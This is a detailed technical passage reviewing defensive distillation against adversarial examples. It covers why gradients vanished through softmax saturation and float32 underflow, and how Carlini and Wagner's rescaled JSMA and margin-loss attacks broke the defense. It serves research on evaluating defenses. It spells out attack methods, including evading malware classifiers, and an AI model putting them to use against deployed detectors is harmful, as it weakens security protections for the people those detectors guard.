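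Grosse and colleagues chose one network design for testing defenses. Without a defense, the attack made these networks miss between 63% and 69% of the malicious apps they had previously caught. After distillation, the attack still succeeded on around 40%, which Grosse and colleagues called rather high. The distilled networks also missed more unaltered malware than the undefended ones. Grosse and colleagues left open why distillation worked so much less well on malware than on images.

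Temperature is a likely reason. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), which tried to replicate the study, notes that the original classifiers became much less accurate at temperatures as low as 10. The replication kept good accuracy at temperatures up to 100 and got much better results from distillation. It then traced the improvement to gradient masking, in which distillation had made the gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

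### What Papernot and colleagues claimed and conceded

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged several limits in the defense paper. The method applies only to models that produce probabilities through a softmax or similar function, because it needs a temperature to raise. They had measured changes only by the number of features, and they called for tests with other distances, especially for data such as malware. They also wrote that the defense might still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, genetic algorithms, and an older optimization attack called L-BFGS. They thought distillation would probably help against these too, and the July follow-up partly answered that question.

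Papernot and colleagues did not compare distillation with standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or penalties on large weights. Earlier work had found that these either failed against adversarial examples or badly hurt accuracy. They also argued that adversarial examples are not a traditional overfitting problem. This is a fair reason to skip the comparison, but it is in tension with their argument that distillation helps because it reduces overfitting.

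Papernot and colleagues made much bolder claims about future attackers. In computer security, a new defense usually prompts a new attack designed to get around it. They argued that distillation would not start such an arms race. They wrote that it was "not clear" how even attackers who knew about the defense could adapt to it. They also expected distilled networks to be "strictly better models" because of their higher confidence.

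The argument depends on the premise that existing attacks were "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". If an attack comes close to the smallest possible change on every network, an attacker can improve little on it, and a rise from 12 pixels to 108 measures a real gain in robustness. But Papernot and colleagues had no proof that this was true of JSMA, which they had called a heuristic. They had good evidence that it worked on ordinary networks, but they still needed to check whether it worked equally well on a distilled one. An attacker who knew about the defense would have started by asking why JSMA was failing.

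## Why did the gradients vanish after distillation?

Defensive distillation made the network's logits far larger, which pushed the softmax probabilities to almost exactly 1 or 0. At those extremes, the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels are tiny, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to zero, leaving JSMA-F with nothing to rank. But the network's labels don't depend on the overall size of its logits, so the adversarial examples can still exist.

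### The derivative of a softmax

At temperature T, the derivative of class i's probability with respect to pixel $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\sum_{l} F_l\,\frac{\partial (Z_i - Z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

Papernot and colleagues derived an equivalent formula. Each term in its sum contains the rate at which the pixel changes the gap between class i's logit and another class's. The probabilities and 1/T scale these rates.

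The softmax is saturated when one class has a probability of almost 1. For every other class, $F_i$ is almost 0, so the derivative is too. For the winning class, $F_i$ is almost 1, but the term that compares the class with itself is zero, and each remaining term contains another class's tiny probability. All the derivatives are therefore close to zero, even if the logits change quickly with the pixel.

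### How training enlarges the logits

The softmax divides the logits by T before they affect the training error. If a network fits its training images well at T = 1, raising T to 100 without changing the logits makes the probabilities almost uniform and the error large. Multiplying every logit by 100 restores the original probabilities. Training can easily do this by increasing the weights in the final layer, because the logits are weighted sums.

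To give the correct class a probability of 99% against a single rival, a network needs a gap between the two logits of about 4.6 at T = 1 and about 460 at T = 100. The teacher needs gaps of this size because it trains on hard labels, which push the correct class toward a probability of 1. The distilled network needs them too, because it has to match the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature.

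Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of each image's logits, a sum known as the L1 norm. It averaged 5.8 on the undistilled network (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 on a network distilled at T = 100 (standard deviation 457), an 83-fold increase. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found less growth in a network that distinguished only two of the ten digits. At T = 30, its logits were roughly 15 times larger, so growth is only approximately proportional to T.

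Katzir and Elovici also ran the experiment that the original evaluation lacked. They trained a single network at a high temperature, without soft labels or a second round of training, then set the temperature back to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reported accuracy and resistance to attack similar to those of the full procedure. This is good evidence that the apparent protection came from the temperature, not the extra information in the soft labels.

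The defense paper already contained a hint of logit growth. On CIFAR-10, average confidence at temperature 1 rose with the training temperature until it nearly equaled the accuracy. If training at a high temperature had not changed the logits, every network would have been about equally confident at temperature 1.

### A worked example

If an image's top logit in an undistilled network is 5 higher than the target class's, the target's probability is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, ignoring the other classes. If brightening a certain pixel closes this gap at a rate of 1, the derivative of that probability with respect to that pixel is also about 0.0067.

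Now suppose that distillation multiplies every logit by exactly T, and the network runs at temperature 1. The gap grows to 5T and the pixel closes it T times faster, so

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x} \approx T e^{-5T}$$

The factor T makes the derivative larger, but the exponential overwhelms it.

| Training temperature | Logit gap | Target probability | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
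| 5 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| 100 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ |

### Why the computer returns zero

With exact arithmetic, JSMA-F could still rank the pixels by derivatives this small. But a float32 number has only eight bits for its exponent, so it starts to lose digits below about 10⁻³⁸. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, gives the smallest positive float32 value as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything less than half of that rounds to zero.

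At T = 20, the target probability in the example is only about 27 times the smallest positive value float32 can store, so it keeps one or two digits of precision at best. Some hardware settings turn numbers this small into zero. At T = 100, the probability is far too small to store. Once the logit gap reaches about 104, the computer stores the target's probability as exactly zero. The chain rule multiplies by that probability, so the target's derivative is then zero for every pixel. JSMA-F accepts only pairs with α > 0, so it finds none and stops.

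A different rounding error begins at much smaller gaps. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes it in the standard softmax code of today's main software libraries. To compute the top class's probability, the code adds the other classes' small exponentials to 1. Once the top logit leads the others combined by about 16.6, the sum rounds to 1 in float32, and the top probability becomes exactly 1. The code then computes a derivative of zero with respect to the top logit, but the derivatives with respect to the other logits stay nonzero until the lead is about 88, so the derivatives no longer cancel out as they should.

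Rounding to zero probably damages JSMA-F too, because β equals −α only if the gains and losses across the classes cancel. A pixel that lowers only the top class's logit raises the probability of every other class, and the top class loses the total. If the computer rounds that loss to zero, β includes only the gains of the classes other than the top class and the target. β is then positive, so the attack rejects a useful pixel.

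In the example, which starts with a gap of 5, the logits reach the lower threshold at a temperature between 3 and 4 and the cutoff of 104 at about 21. JSMA's success rate on MNIST fell from 82% at T = 2 to 25% at T = 5, and to about 1% at T = 20. The match is at most suggestive, because gaps vary widely between images and Theano, the software Papernot and colleagues used in 2015, may have rounded differently.

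Running the network with the same weights in 64-bit instead of 32-bit floating point would have been an easy check. The smallest positive 64-bit number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so even the derivative of 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ at T = 100, which rounds to zero in 32-bit, would be nonzero.

The same problem can occur without distillation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traced zero gradients at the softmax layer to 32-bit arithmetic in the widely used PyTorch library. Yu, Xu and Su (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding as key reasons some gradient attacks make networks look more robust than they are.

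### The factor of 10³⁰

Papernot and colleagues measured the small gradients and presented them as evidence that defensive distillation worked. They computed the average size of the derivatives for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Average derivative | No distillation | Distilled, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 images | 172 images |
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 images | 7,908 images |

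"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that distillation had reduced the gradients by factors of more than 10³⁰ and concluded that distillation had made the network smoother around the images.

Float32 loses precision at values as small as 10⁻⁴⁰. The 7,908 images could have had true averages of 10⁻⁵⁰ or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which are indistinguishable in float32. The factor of 10³⁰ therefore reflects the limits of the number format as well as the network. In the worked example, the true reduction at T = 100 is a factor of about 10²¹³.

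Derivatives this small also can't be typical of the network as a whole. The color values in these CIFAR-10 images run from −2.22 to 2.62, a range of less than 5, and each image has 3,072 of them. If every derivative stayed near 10⁻⁴⁰ along the path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck, no probability could change by more than about 10⁻³⁶. Yet the network gives the two pictures different labels with high confidence, so the derivatives must be large somewhere between them.

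Papernot and colleagues measured the gradients only at the test images, where the distilled network is flat. At the decision boundary, where two classes tie, the network is steeper than it was before distillation. With two classes, each has a probability of 0.5 at the boundary, and the derivative in the worked example is T/4, which is 0.25 for the undistilled network and 25 after distillation at T = 100. Distillation concentrated the change in output near the boundary, whereas a defender would want the output to change smoothly.

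### The step that fails

In their mathematical analysis, Papernot and colleagues held the logits fixed while raising the temperature T. This makes the factor 1/T in the derivative smaller, so they concluded that a high temperature always makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels.

Even with fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks the softmax's derivative only once T is large enough. With two classes and a logit gap of 5, the derivative first rises from about 0.007 at T = 1 to 0.04 at T = 5, because the higher temperature brings the softmax out of saturation. It then falls to about 0.002 at T = 100.

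The bigger problem is that the logits don't stay fixed. If training makes them T times larger, their derivatives also grow by a factor of T, which cancels the 1/T:

$$\frac{F_i}{T}\sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial (T Z_i - T Z_l)}{\partial x_j} = F_i\sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial (Z_i - Z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

The right-hand side is the derivative for the undistilled network at temperature 1, so the distilled network is exactly as sensitive at its training temperature as an undistilled one is at temperature 1.

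Papernot and colleagues wrongly assumed that training had built low sensitivity into the weights, so that it would survive the return to T = 1. Training had only produced large logits, and returning to T = 1 removed the division that had kept them in a normal range. Papernot and colleagues correctly predicted that the deployed network would have small gradients, but the gradients are small because the temperature dropped at the end, not because it was high during training.

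They also argued that the drop should be harmless because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes. That is correct, but it undermines the case for the defense.

### Why rescaling removes no adversarial examples

A network gives an image the label with the highest logit. Multiply all the logits by the same positive constant c. For any two classes i and j and any image x,

$$Z_i(x) > Z_j(x) \iff c\,Z_i(x) > c\,Z_j(x)$$

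Rescaling the logits does not change the order of the classes for any image, so every label stays the same. The decision boundaries, where the two highest logits are equal, do not move. Whether an altered image is an adversarial example depends only on its label and its distance from the original, and rescaling affects neither. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, make the same point and designed their attack to give the same result whatever the scale of the logits.

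Multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant c doesn't change which class it predicts for any image, so the smallest change that fools the network also stays the same, by any measure of distance. But a large enough c makes the derivatives of the probabilities arbitrarily small at any image that isn't exactly on a decision boundary. Multiplying a fragile network's logits by 100 can therefore produce the kind of gradients that Papernot and colleagues reported without making the network any more robust, so small gradients at the test images are not evidence of robustness on their own.

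Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that someone else had trained with a different defense. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times while keeping the total change within a limit. Almost every entry in the gradient was zero. The network labeled 81.3% of the test images correctly without an attack and 78.9% under this one. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which changes no labels, the same attack became much more effective. A combination of stronger attacks cut accuracy to 40.2%.

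Whether the gradient vanishes also depends on what the attacker differentiates. The derivative of the target's probability contains that probability as a factor, but the derivative of its logarithm does not. In the worked example, the derivative of the logarithm is about T, so distillation makes it larger. Katzir and Elovici found that a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method fooled their two-digit network distilled at T = 30. That attack uses the training error computed with the target as the correct label. They then proved that distillation does not shrink this error's derivative with respect to the target's logit.

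Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, found that L-BFGS stalled on distilled networks with the same error. The order of the calculation may explain the difference. If the software computes the probability first, it may get zero before it takes the logarithm.

Katzir and Elovici concluded that distillation is ineffective against targeted attacks but highly effective against untargeted ones, where any wrong label will do. This overstates the protection against untargeted attacks, because a successful targeted attack also produces a wrong label. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label results can therefore run a targeted attack.

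### A distilled network is not an exact copy

The proof covers a network whose logits are an exact multiple of another's, and a distilled network only approximates this. It is trained separately and has its own weights. Its accuracy differs slightly from the undistilled network's, so the two must disagree on some images, and their boundaries can't be identical. Its logits also grow by a factor that only roughly follows T.

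Pure rescaling doesn't easily explain one result. If a distilled network were an exact multiple of an undistilled one, dividing its logits by T would restore the original network, and every attack would work as well as before. But Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign method after this division, and they could not explain why. Their own attacks also needed slightly larger changes on distilled networks in most tests. The networks' decision boundaries may therefore differ, and the proof can't rule this out. The proof shows that the vanished gradients are not evidence of robustness, but showing how fragile a distilled network is requires an attack that works without them.

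## Why did the logit version fail too, and how was the attack repaired?

JSMA-F failed on distilled networks because it differentiates probabilities, and those gradients vanish. JSMA-Z's derivatives never pass through the softmax, so vanishing gradients can't explain a failure there. Carlini and Wagner reported that JSMA-Z failed too, but the separate reason they gave doesn't fully explain it, and a later test found that JSMA-Z succeeds. Carlini and Wagner's repaired attack avoided the issue by dividing the logits by the temperature and then differentiating the probabilities.

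### Which version did distillation stop?

The original JSMA experiments used logits, so in July 2016 Carlini and Wagner tried to explain why distillation stopped the logit version. They mentioned only in a footnote that Papernot and colleagues had used probabilities against distilled networks, and added that this changed none of their results. It didn't affect their repaired attack, but it did affect their explanation, because they had analyzed an attack that was never run in the original evaluation. In their August paper, they attributed the failure of JSMA-F to saturation and the failure of JSMA-Z to a "completely different reason."

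The confusion continued after both papers. Papernot and colleagues had used both the probability and logit versions, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credited Carlini and Wagner with introducing the probability version, and Wiyatno and Xu credited them with the logit version. When Papernot and McDaniel revised the defense in 2017, they blamed gradient masking and "numerical instabilities" in the original method, which fits the version used in the original evaluation.

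### The explanation for JSMA-Z

According to Carlini and Wagner, JSMA-Z fails because it gives equal weight to every rival class. A class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has a probability of practically zero, while a fall in the top class's logit from 10 to 0 may change the probabilities completely, yet JSMA-Z counts both as a change of 10. In one of their examples, changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects the pixel because α is 10 and β is 15, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the top class.

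They found it "perhaps surprising" that JSMA-Z works on ordinary networks at all. They argued that distillation makes the flaw worse because, once the logits are T times larger, slight variation in the logit of a very unlikely class can stop the attack from changing the input at all.

Weighting all rival classes equally weakens the attack only modestly on an ordinary network. When Combey and colleagues weighted each class by its probability instead, the success rate rose by about ten percentage points. On an undistilled MNIST network, with the usual limit of 112 pixels, it rose from 87.34% to 96.98%, and the average number of changes fell from 44.6 to 38.1. On CIFAR-10 the success rate rose from 84.91% to 94.99%. Distillation would have to magnify this flaw greatly to make JSMA-Z "fail spectacularly", as Carlini and Wagner put it.

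Larger logits alone don't magnify it. Suppose the distilled network's logits are exactly T times those of an ordinary network. For every pair of pixels,

$$\alpha'_{pq} = T\alpha_{pq}, \qquad \beta'_{pq} = T\beta_{pq}, \qquad -\alpha'_{pq}\beta'_{pq} = T^2\,(-\alpha_{pq}\beta_{pq})$$

The signs stay the same, so the same pairs meet the two conditions. Every score grows by the same factor, so the same pair still has the highest score. The attack then turns those two pixels white, however large the score was, and both networks give the new image the same label. Each later step also starts from the same image on both networks, so JSMA-Z makes identical changes and succeeds on the same images. In Carlini and Wagner's example, distillation at T = 100 would turn the changes of 10 and 15 into 1,000 and 1,500. The attack would reject the pixel, as it would have before distillation.

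So uniform growth in the logits can't be the whole cause. Distillation would have to change the logits unevenly, for instance by making those of very unlikely classes more sensitive to the pixels relative to the target's. Carlini and Wagner measured only the total size of the logits, so we can't tell from their measurements whether this happened.

Another possible cause is a shift shared by all the logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but affects JSMA-Z. If brightening a pair of pixels increases this shift at a rate s, α rises by s and, on a ten-class network, β rises by 9s, which may make β positive.

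Training exerts little control over this shift. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) gives the derivative of the training error L with respect to the logits at temperature T:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z} = \frac{1}{T}\,(P - Y)$$

Here P is the list of probabilities at that temperature, and Y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Both lists sum to 1, so the entries of the derivative sum to 0, and the error does not directly push all the logits up or down together. The same holds for soft labels, which also sum to 1. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for every image but differ in how far their logits are shifted together, and JSMA-Z might work on one and fail on the other. If this conjecture is right, different researchers could get different results.

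### The 2018 retest

The two versions did get different results when Wiyatno and Xu ran them on networks distilled at T = 1 and T = 100. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. The table shows their results for the attacks that brighten pixels.

| Dataset and temperature | JSMA-F success | JSMA-F average changes | JSMA-Z success | JSMA-Z average changes |
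|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, T = 1 | 100% | 17.9 | 100% | 52.0 |
| MNIST, T = 100 | 0.1% | 2.6 | 100% | 37.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T = 1 | 100% | 17.5 | 100% | 45.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T = 100 | 2.6% | 3.6 | 100% | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, T = 1 | 100% | 15.5 | 100% | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-10, T = 100 | 4.5% | 2.9 | 100% | 46.8 |

JSMA-F's failure closely matches the original evaluation, which found success rates of 0.45% on MNIST and 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The few successes took only about three changes, so those images were probably already very close to a decision boundary, where the softmax is not saturated.

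JSMA-Z succeeded every time, and Wiyatno and Xu noted that this contradicted Carlini and Wagner. The logit attack that darkens pixels also worked at T = 100, with success rates from 95.6% to 100%. On two of the three datasets, the brightening attack needed fewer changes at T = 100 than at T = 1, though it should have needed more if distillation had magnified the flaw in JSMA-Z.

Wiyatno and Xu's test was lenient because it set no limit on the number of changes and counted only the easiest target for each image. The missing limit probably matters less than the choice of target. The attack averaged 37.1 changes on MNIST, so at most a third of the attempts can have needed more than 112. On Carlini and Wagner's undistilled MNIST network, however, JSMA-Z averaged 20 changes for the easiest target and 180 for the hardest, so a network could be fooled every time on the easiest target and still resist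 many of the others.

A lenient success criterion doesn't explain why the two papers disagree, though. Carlini and Wagner also counted an attack as successful however many pixels it changed, at least on undistilled networks, yet they wrote that all the previous attacks failed to find adversarial examples on distilled ones. They published no success rate for JSMA-Z on distilled networks. They reran JSMA at a range of temperatures and saw its success fall rapidly, but they didn't say which version they used.

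Other tests gave conflicting results. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the CleverHans version of JSMA on an MNIST network distilled at T = 50, allowing it to change up to a quarter of the pixels. In the examples they showed, it turned 0s and 1s into every other digit. In a small study, none of 11 people thought the target was the most likely reading of the digits altered to fool the distilled network, so the attack had not simply drawn new digits. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not say which outputs the software differentiated, but the attack's success at this temperature suggests that it used logits. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, defined JSMA with logits and reported that distillation still blocked it. But a definition in a paper doesn't prove what the code did, as the original evaluation of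 distillation shows.

The retest by Wiyatno and Xu is the best evidence of the three because it has figures for both versions on the same networks. It suggests that distillation does not generally stop JSMA-Z. The failure of JSMA-Z in Carlini and Wagner's tests remains unexplained. Their networks may have differed in a way that matters to this attack, such as in the shared shift, or their code may have differed.

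### The repair of July 2016

Carlini and Wagner's repaired attack works like this:

1. Divide the logits by the training temperature and compute softened probabilities, $\hat F = \text{softmax}(Z/T)$.
2. Differentiate these probabilities, not the logits, with respect to every pixel.
3. Change the single pixel with the best score, and repeat until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit.

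The division happens only in the attacker's calculation and changes no labels, so any image that fools the softened network also fools the deployed one. It restores the derivatives because it shrinks the logit gap, from 500 to 5 in the earlier worked example for T = 100.

For the score, Carlini and Wagner replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β. For a single pixel p, the attack chooses

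$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j} \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

The second term of the formula is always zero because the probabilities sum to one, which leaves twice the derivative of the target's probability. The attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's softened probability fastest, even though the formula appears to balance the target against the other classes.

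The change therefore repairs JSMA-F rather than JSMA-Z. If a distilled network's logits were an exact multiple of an ordinary network's, the repaired attack would use the same derivatives as JSMA-F on the ordinary network.

It also explains why Carlini and Wagner lost no accuracy when they searched single pixels instead of pairs, because with probabilities the best pair is just the two best pixels. They reported slightly better results with the difference than with the product, which is harder to explain, since both rules give the same ranking as long as some pixel raises the target's probability. The gain may come from the new rule not requiring α to be positive, which lets the attack continue when no pixel helps.

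On MNIST, the only dataset they tried in July, the repaired attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at T = 100, and it changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original evaluation had reported a success rate of 0.45% at that temperature. Carlini and Wagner also checked that the attack worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100. (They give 36.4 pixels as 4.7% of 768, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the figure should be 4.6%.)

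Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded in only 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concluded only that distillation made the network no more secure, although these numbers, read literally, mean that it made the network easier to fool. They called the comparison "not an entirely fair" one because they had changed the attack specifically to do better against distilled networks.

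Their caution was right, since 86% understates how easily an attacker can fool an ordinary network. The most effective attack on each network succeeds 96.4% of the time with distillation and 95.89% without it. The second figure is for JSMA-F in the original evaluation. The two figures come from separately trained networks, so the small difference between them isn't meaningful.

The divisor may have contributed to the lower figure. Carlini and Wagner did not say what they divided the undistilled network's logits by. Dividing ordinary logits by 100 would make the probabilities of all K classes almost equal, and the derivative would then be approximately

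$$\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} \approx \frac{1}{KT}\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_p} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_p}\right)$$

This sum gives every class the same weight, however improbable the class is, and Carlini and Wagner had criticized JSMA-Z for the same flaw. A divisor that is too large can therefore weaken the attack, while one that is too small leaves the softmax saturated.

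Wiyatno and Xu left the repaired attack out of their retest because they did not assume that the attacker knew about the defense. But a white-box attacker can compute the logits, see that they are unusually large and try a few divisors. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) similarly rescales the logits by a single constant to attack networks that store their weights at very low precision. The paper writes the attacker's gradient as the product of two factors, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits and the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. The gradient vanishes if either factor does. In a distilled network the first factor vanishes, which is why rescaling the logits by one constant can restore the gradient.

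### The same division in other attacks

Carlini and Wagner wrote that the division would also repair L-BFGS. That attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_{F,t}(x')$$

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second falls as the network's prediction moves toward the target label t. The constant c sets the balance between them. On a distilled network the derivative of the second term rounded to zero, so the search stopped without making progress. Dividing the logits by T or using a loss based on logits prevents the rounding. Deepfool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly steps toward an estimate of the nearest decision boundary, failed for the same reason as L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner did not say whether the division repairs Deepfool.

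After the division, distillation still resisted only the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner could not explain this and gave no figures. They cited the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel, but it describes no experiment with divided logits, so there is very little published evidence for the exception.

Later work explains why the untargeted method fails without the division. In the derivative P − Y, Y has its 1 at the correct class. A distilled network already gives that class a probability of almost 1, so every entry is almost zero. In a targeted attack, Y has its 1 at the target class instead, so the entry there is almost −1. Katzir and Elovici used this to explain why simple targeted attacks succeed. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen the effect in networks distilled at T = 50. On MNIST and on notMNIST (a set of images of letters), the untargeted method usually returned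 the original image unchanged, while the targeted method fooled distilled networks much as it fooled others.

JSMA doesn't fit this theory well, because it is a targeted attack and distillation still stopped it. Katzir and Elovici suggested that one pixel of each pair serves to lower the correct class's score, and that this half of the attack depends on a gradient that vanishes. But JSMA scores both pixels on how much they raise the target class and how much they lower the others. The simpler reason is that JSMA-F differentiates the target's probability, while the targeted sign method differentiates the logarithm of that probability.

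None of this explains why the attack would fail after the division, when the gradients are no longer tiny. The attack uses only the sign of each derivative, so the factor 1/T has no effect. The temperature can still change the direction of the attack through P, because a higher temperature gives the less likely classes more influence. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) describes an extreme case where the direction reversed at a temperature between 0.6 and 0.7. But this happened in networks with binary weights, and the same experiment showed no such effect in full-precision networks, which the distillation experiments used.

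A simpler possibility is that the attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner used the targeted version. On their undistilled MNIST network, it reached a random target only 42% of the time and never reached the hardest target, even though they searched for a value of ε that worked. If the attack did equally badly on a distilled network after the division, distillation would have seemed effective without adding any protection. The 88% that Papernot and McDaniel reported for an undefended network is the wrong baseline because it came from the untargeted version. Croce and Hein later showed, on a different network, that the division can work for attacks of this type.

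## How did Carlini and Wagner's new attacks defeat the defense?

In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner posted three new attacks, one for each measure of distance. The attacks work from the logits, so a saturated softmax can't interfere with them, and all three fooled the distilled networks in every attempt. On MNIST, the L0 attack changed an average of 19 pixels to reach a random target on a distilled network, compared with 16 on an undefended one. Unlike the repaired JSMA, the new attacks don't require the attacker to know or guess the training temperature.

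### Replacing the label with a penalty

An attacker who wants the network to give image x the label t is looking for the smallest change δ that achieves it:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here D is the distance, C is the label the network assigns, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The condition on the label is the hard part because the label changes abruptly, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction.

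Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the label with a function f that is positive until the network gives the target label, and zero or negative once it does. They added this function to the distance as a penalty:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant c sets how heavily progress toward the target counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the image nearly unchanged, and if it is too large, distance has almost no effect on the search. The older L-BFGS attack had the same general form and used the training error as f, but nobody had systematically compared the alternatives.

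### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table shows the results for a random target on an undefended network. In the formulas, $(e)^+$ means e if e is positive and zero otherwise, and softplus, $\log(1+\exp(e))$, is a smooth version of $(e)^+$.

| Objective | Formula | Success | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, training error | $-\log F_t$, plus a constant | 100% | 4.35 |
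| f2 | $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | $-\log(2F_t)$ | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6, margin loss | $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 100% | 3.53 |

The averages include only successful attempts, so the 3.22 for f2 doesn't make it the best choice. It failed on more than half the cases, presumably the harder ones. Against the hardest target for each image, f2 succeeded only 18% of the time, while f6 still succeeded every time. (These distances are about twice those of the finished L2 attack on MNIST, so they are only useful for comparing the objectives with each other.)

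The best-performing function, f6, is the margin loss, which subtracts the target's logit from the largest logit among the other classes. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal.

The table gives corrected formulas for f1 and f5. As printed in the paper, f1 goes down as the target becomes less likely, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. With the natural corrections, the two differ only by a constant, so they have the same derivatives and should perform equally well. But f1 needed changes about 22% larger than f5 did, which suggests that the experiment used a different formula for one of them or that the software computed them differently.

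### Why raw probabilities did badly

Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 images from each of the two small datasets. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat near the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

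A two-class example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the target's logit starts 14 below the other class's and the gap shrinks by 7 for every unit of L2 distance, so the boundary is 2 units away. The attack minimizes the squared distance plus c times the penalty f. At distance s, the squared distance pulls the image back toward the original with a force of 2s, and the penalty pulls it toward the target with a force of c times the slope of f.

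With the margin loss, the slope is a constant 7. The backward pull at the boundary is 4, so the attack needs a c of only 4/7, or about 0.57. At that value, the two terms have a similar influence for most of the path.

f4 uses the target's raw probability, and its slope at the start is about $7e^{-14}$, or 0.000006. The search stalls within about a seventh of a unit unless c is at least 18,000. But at the boundary the slope is 1.75, so the same c produces a pull of over 31,000 toward the target, against a pull of 4 back toward the start. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the search then moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest, even if a slightly different direction would change the image much less.

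Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, which is roughly half a million times larger. When they tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average constant for f4 was about a million.

They applied this explanation to f1 as well as f4, but it doesn't suit f1, because the logarithm keeps the derivative large. The strong result for f5 also shows that an objective can go through the softmax and still work, provided that it takes a logarithm. With only two classes, f5 and f7 are in fact the same function:

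$$-\log(2F_t) = \log\left(1 + e^{Z_{\text{other}} - Z_t}\right) - \log 2$$

On a distilled network, though, rounding can still spoil the logarithm. The margin loss avoids this because it uses no exponentials and only subtracts one logit from another.

### What the margin loss does on a distilled network

The finished attacks use a slightly more general form of the margin loss:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

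κ (kappa) is how much the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed every other logit. At κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by moving past the decision boundary, so it stays as close to the original input as it can. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for all the results in this section and larger values to make examples that transfer to other networks.

The margin loss also avoids the weaknesses of JSMA-Z. It depends only on the difference between the target class's logit and the largest other logit, so a class with no chance of being predicted can't block a useful change, and a shift shared by all the logits cancels out.

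Larger logits don't hurt it either. If distillation multiplies every logit by T, the margin loss also becomes T times larger, and the attacker can compensate by dividing c by T:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \frac{c}{T}\cdot T f(x+\delta) = \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

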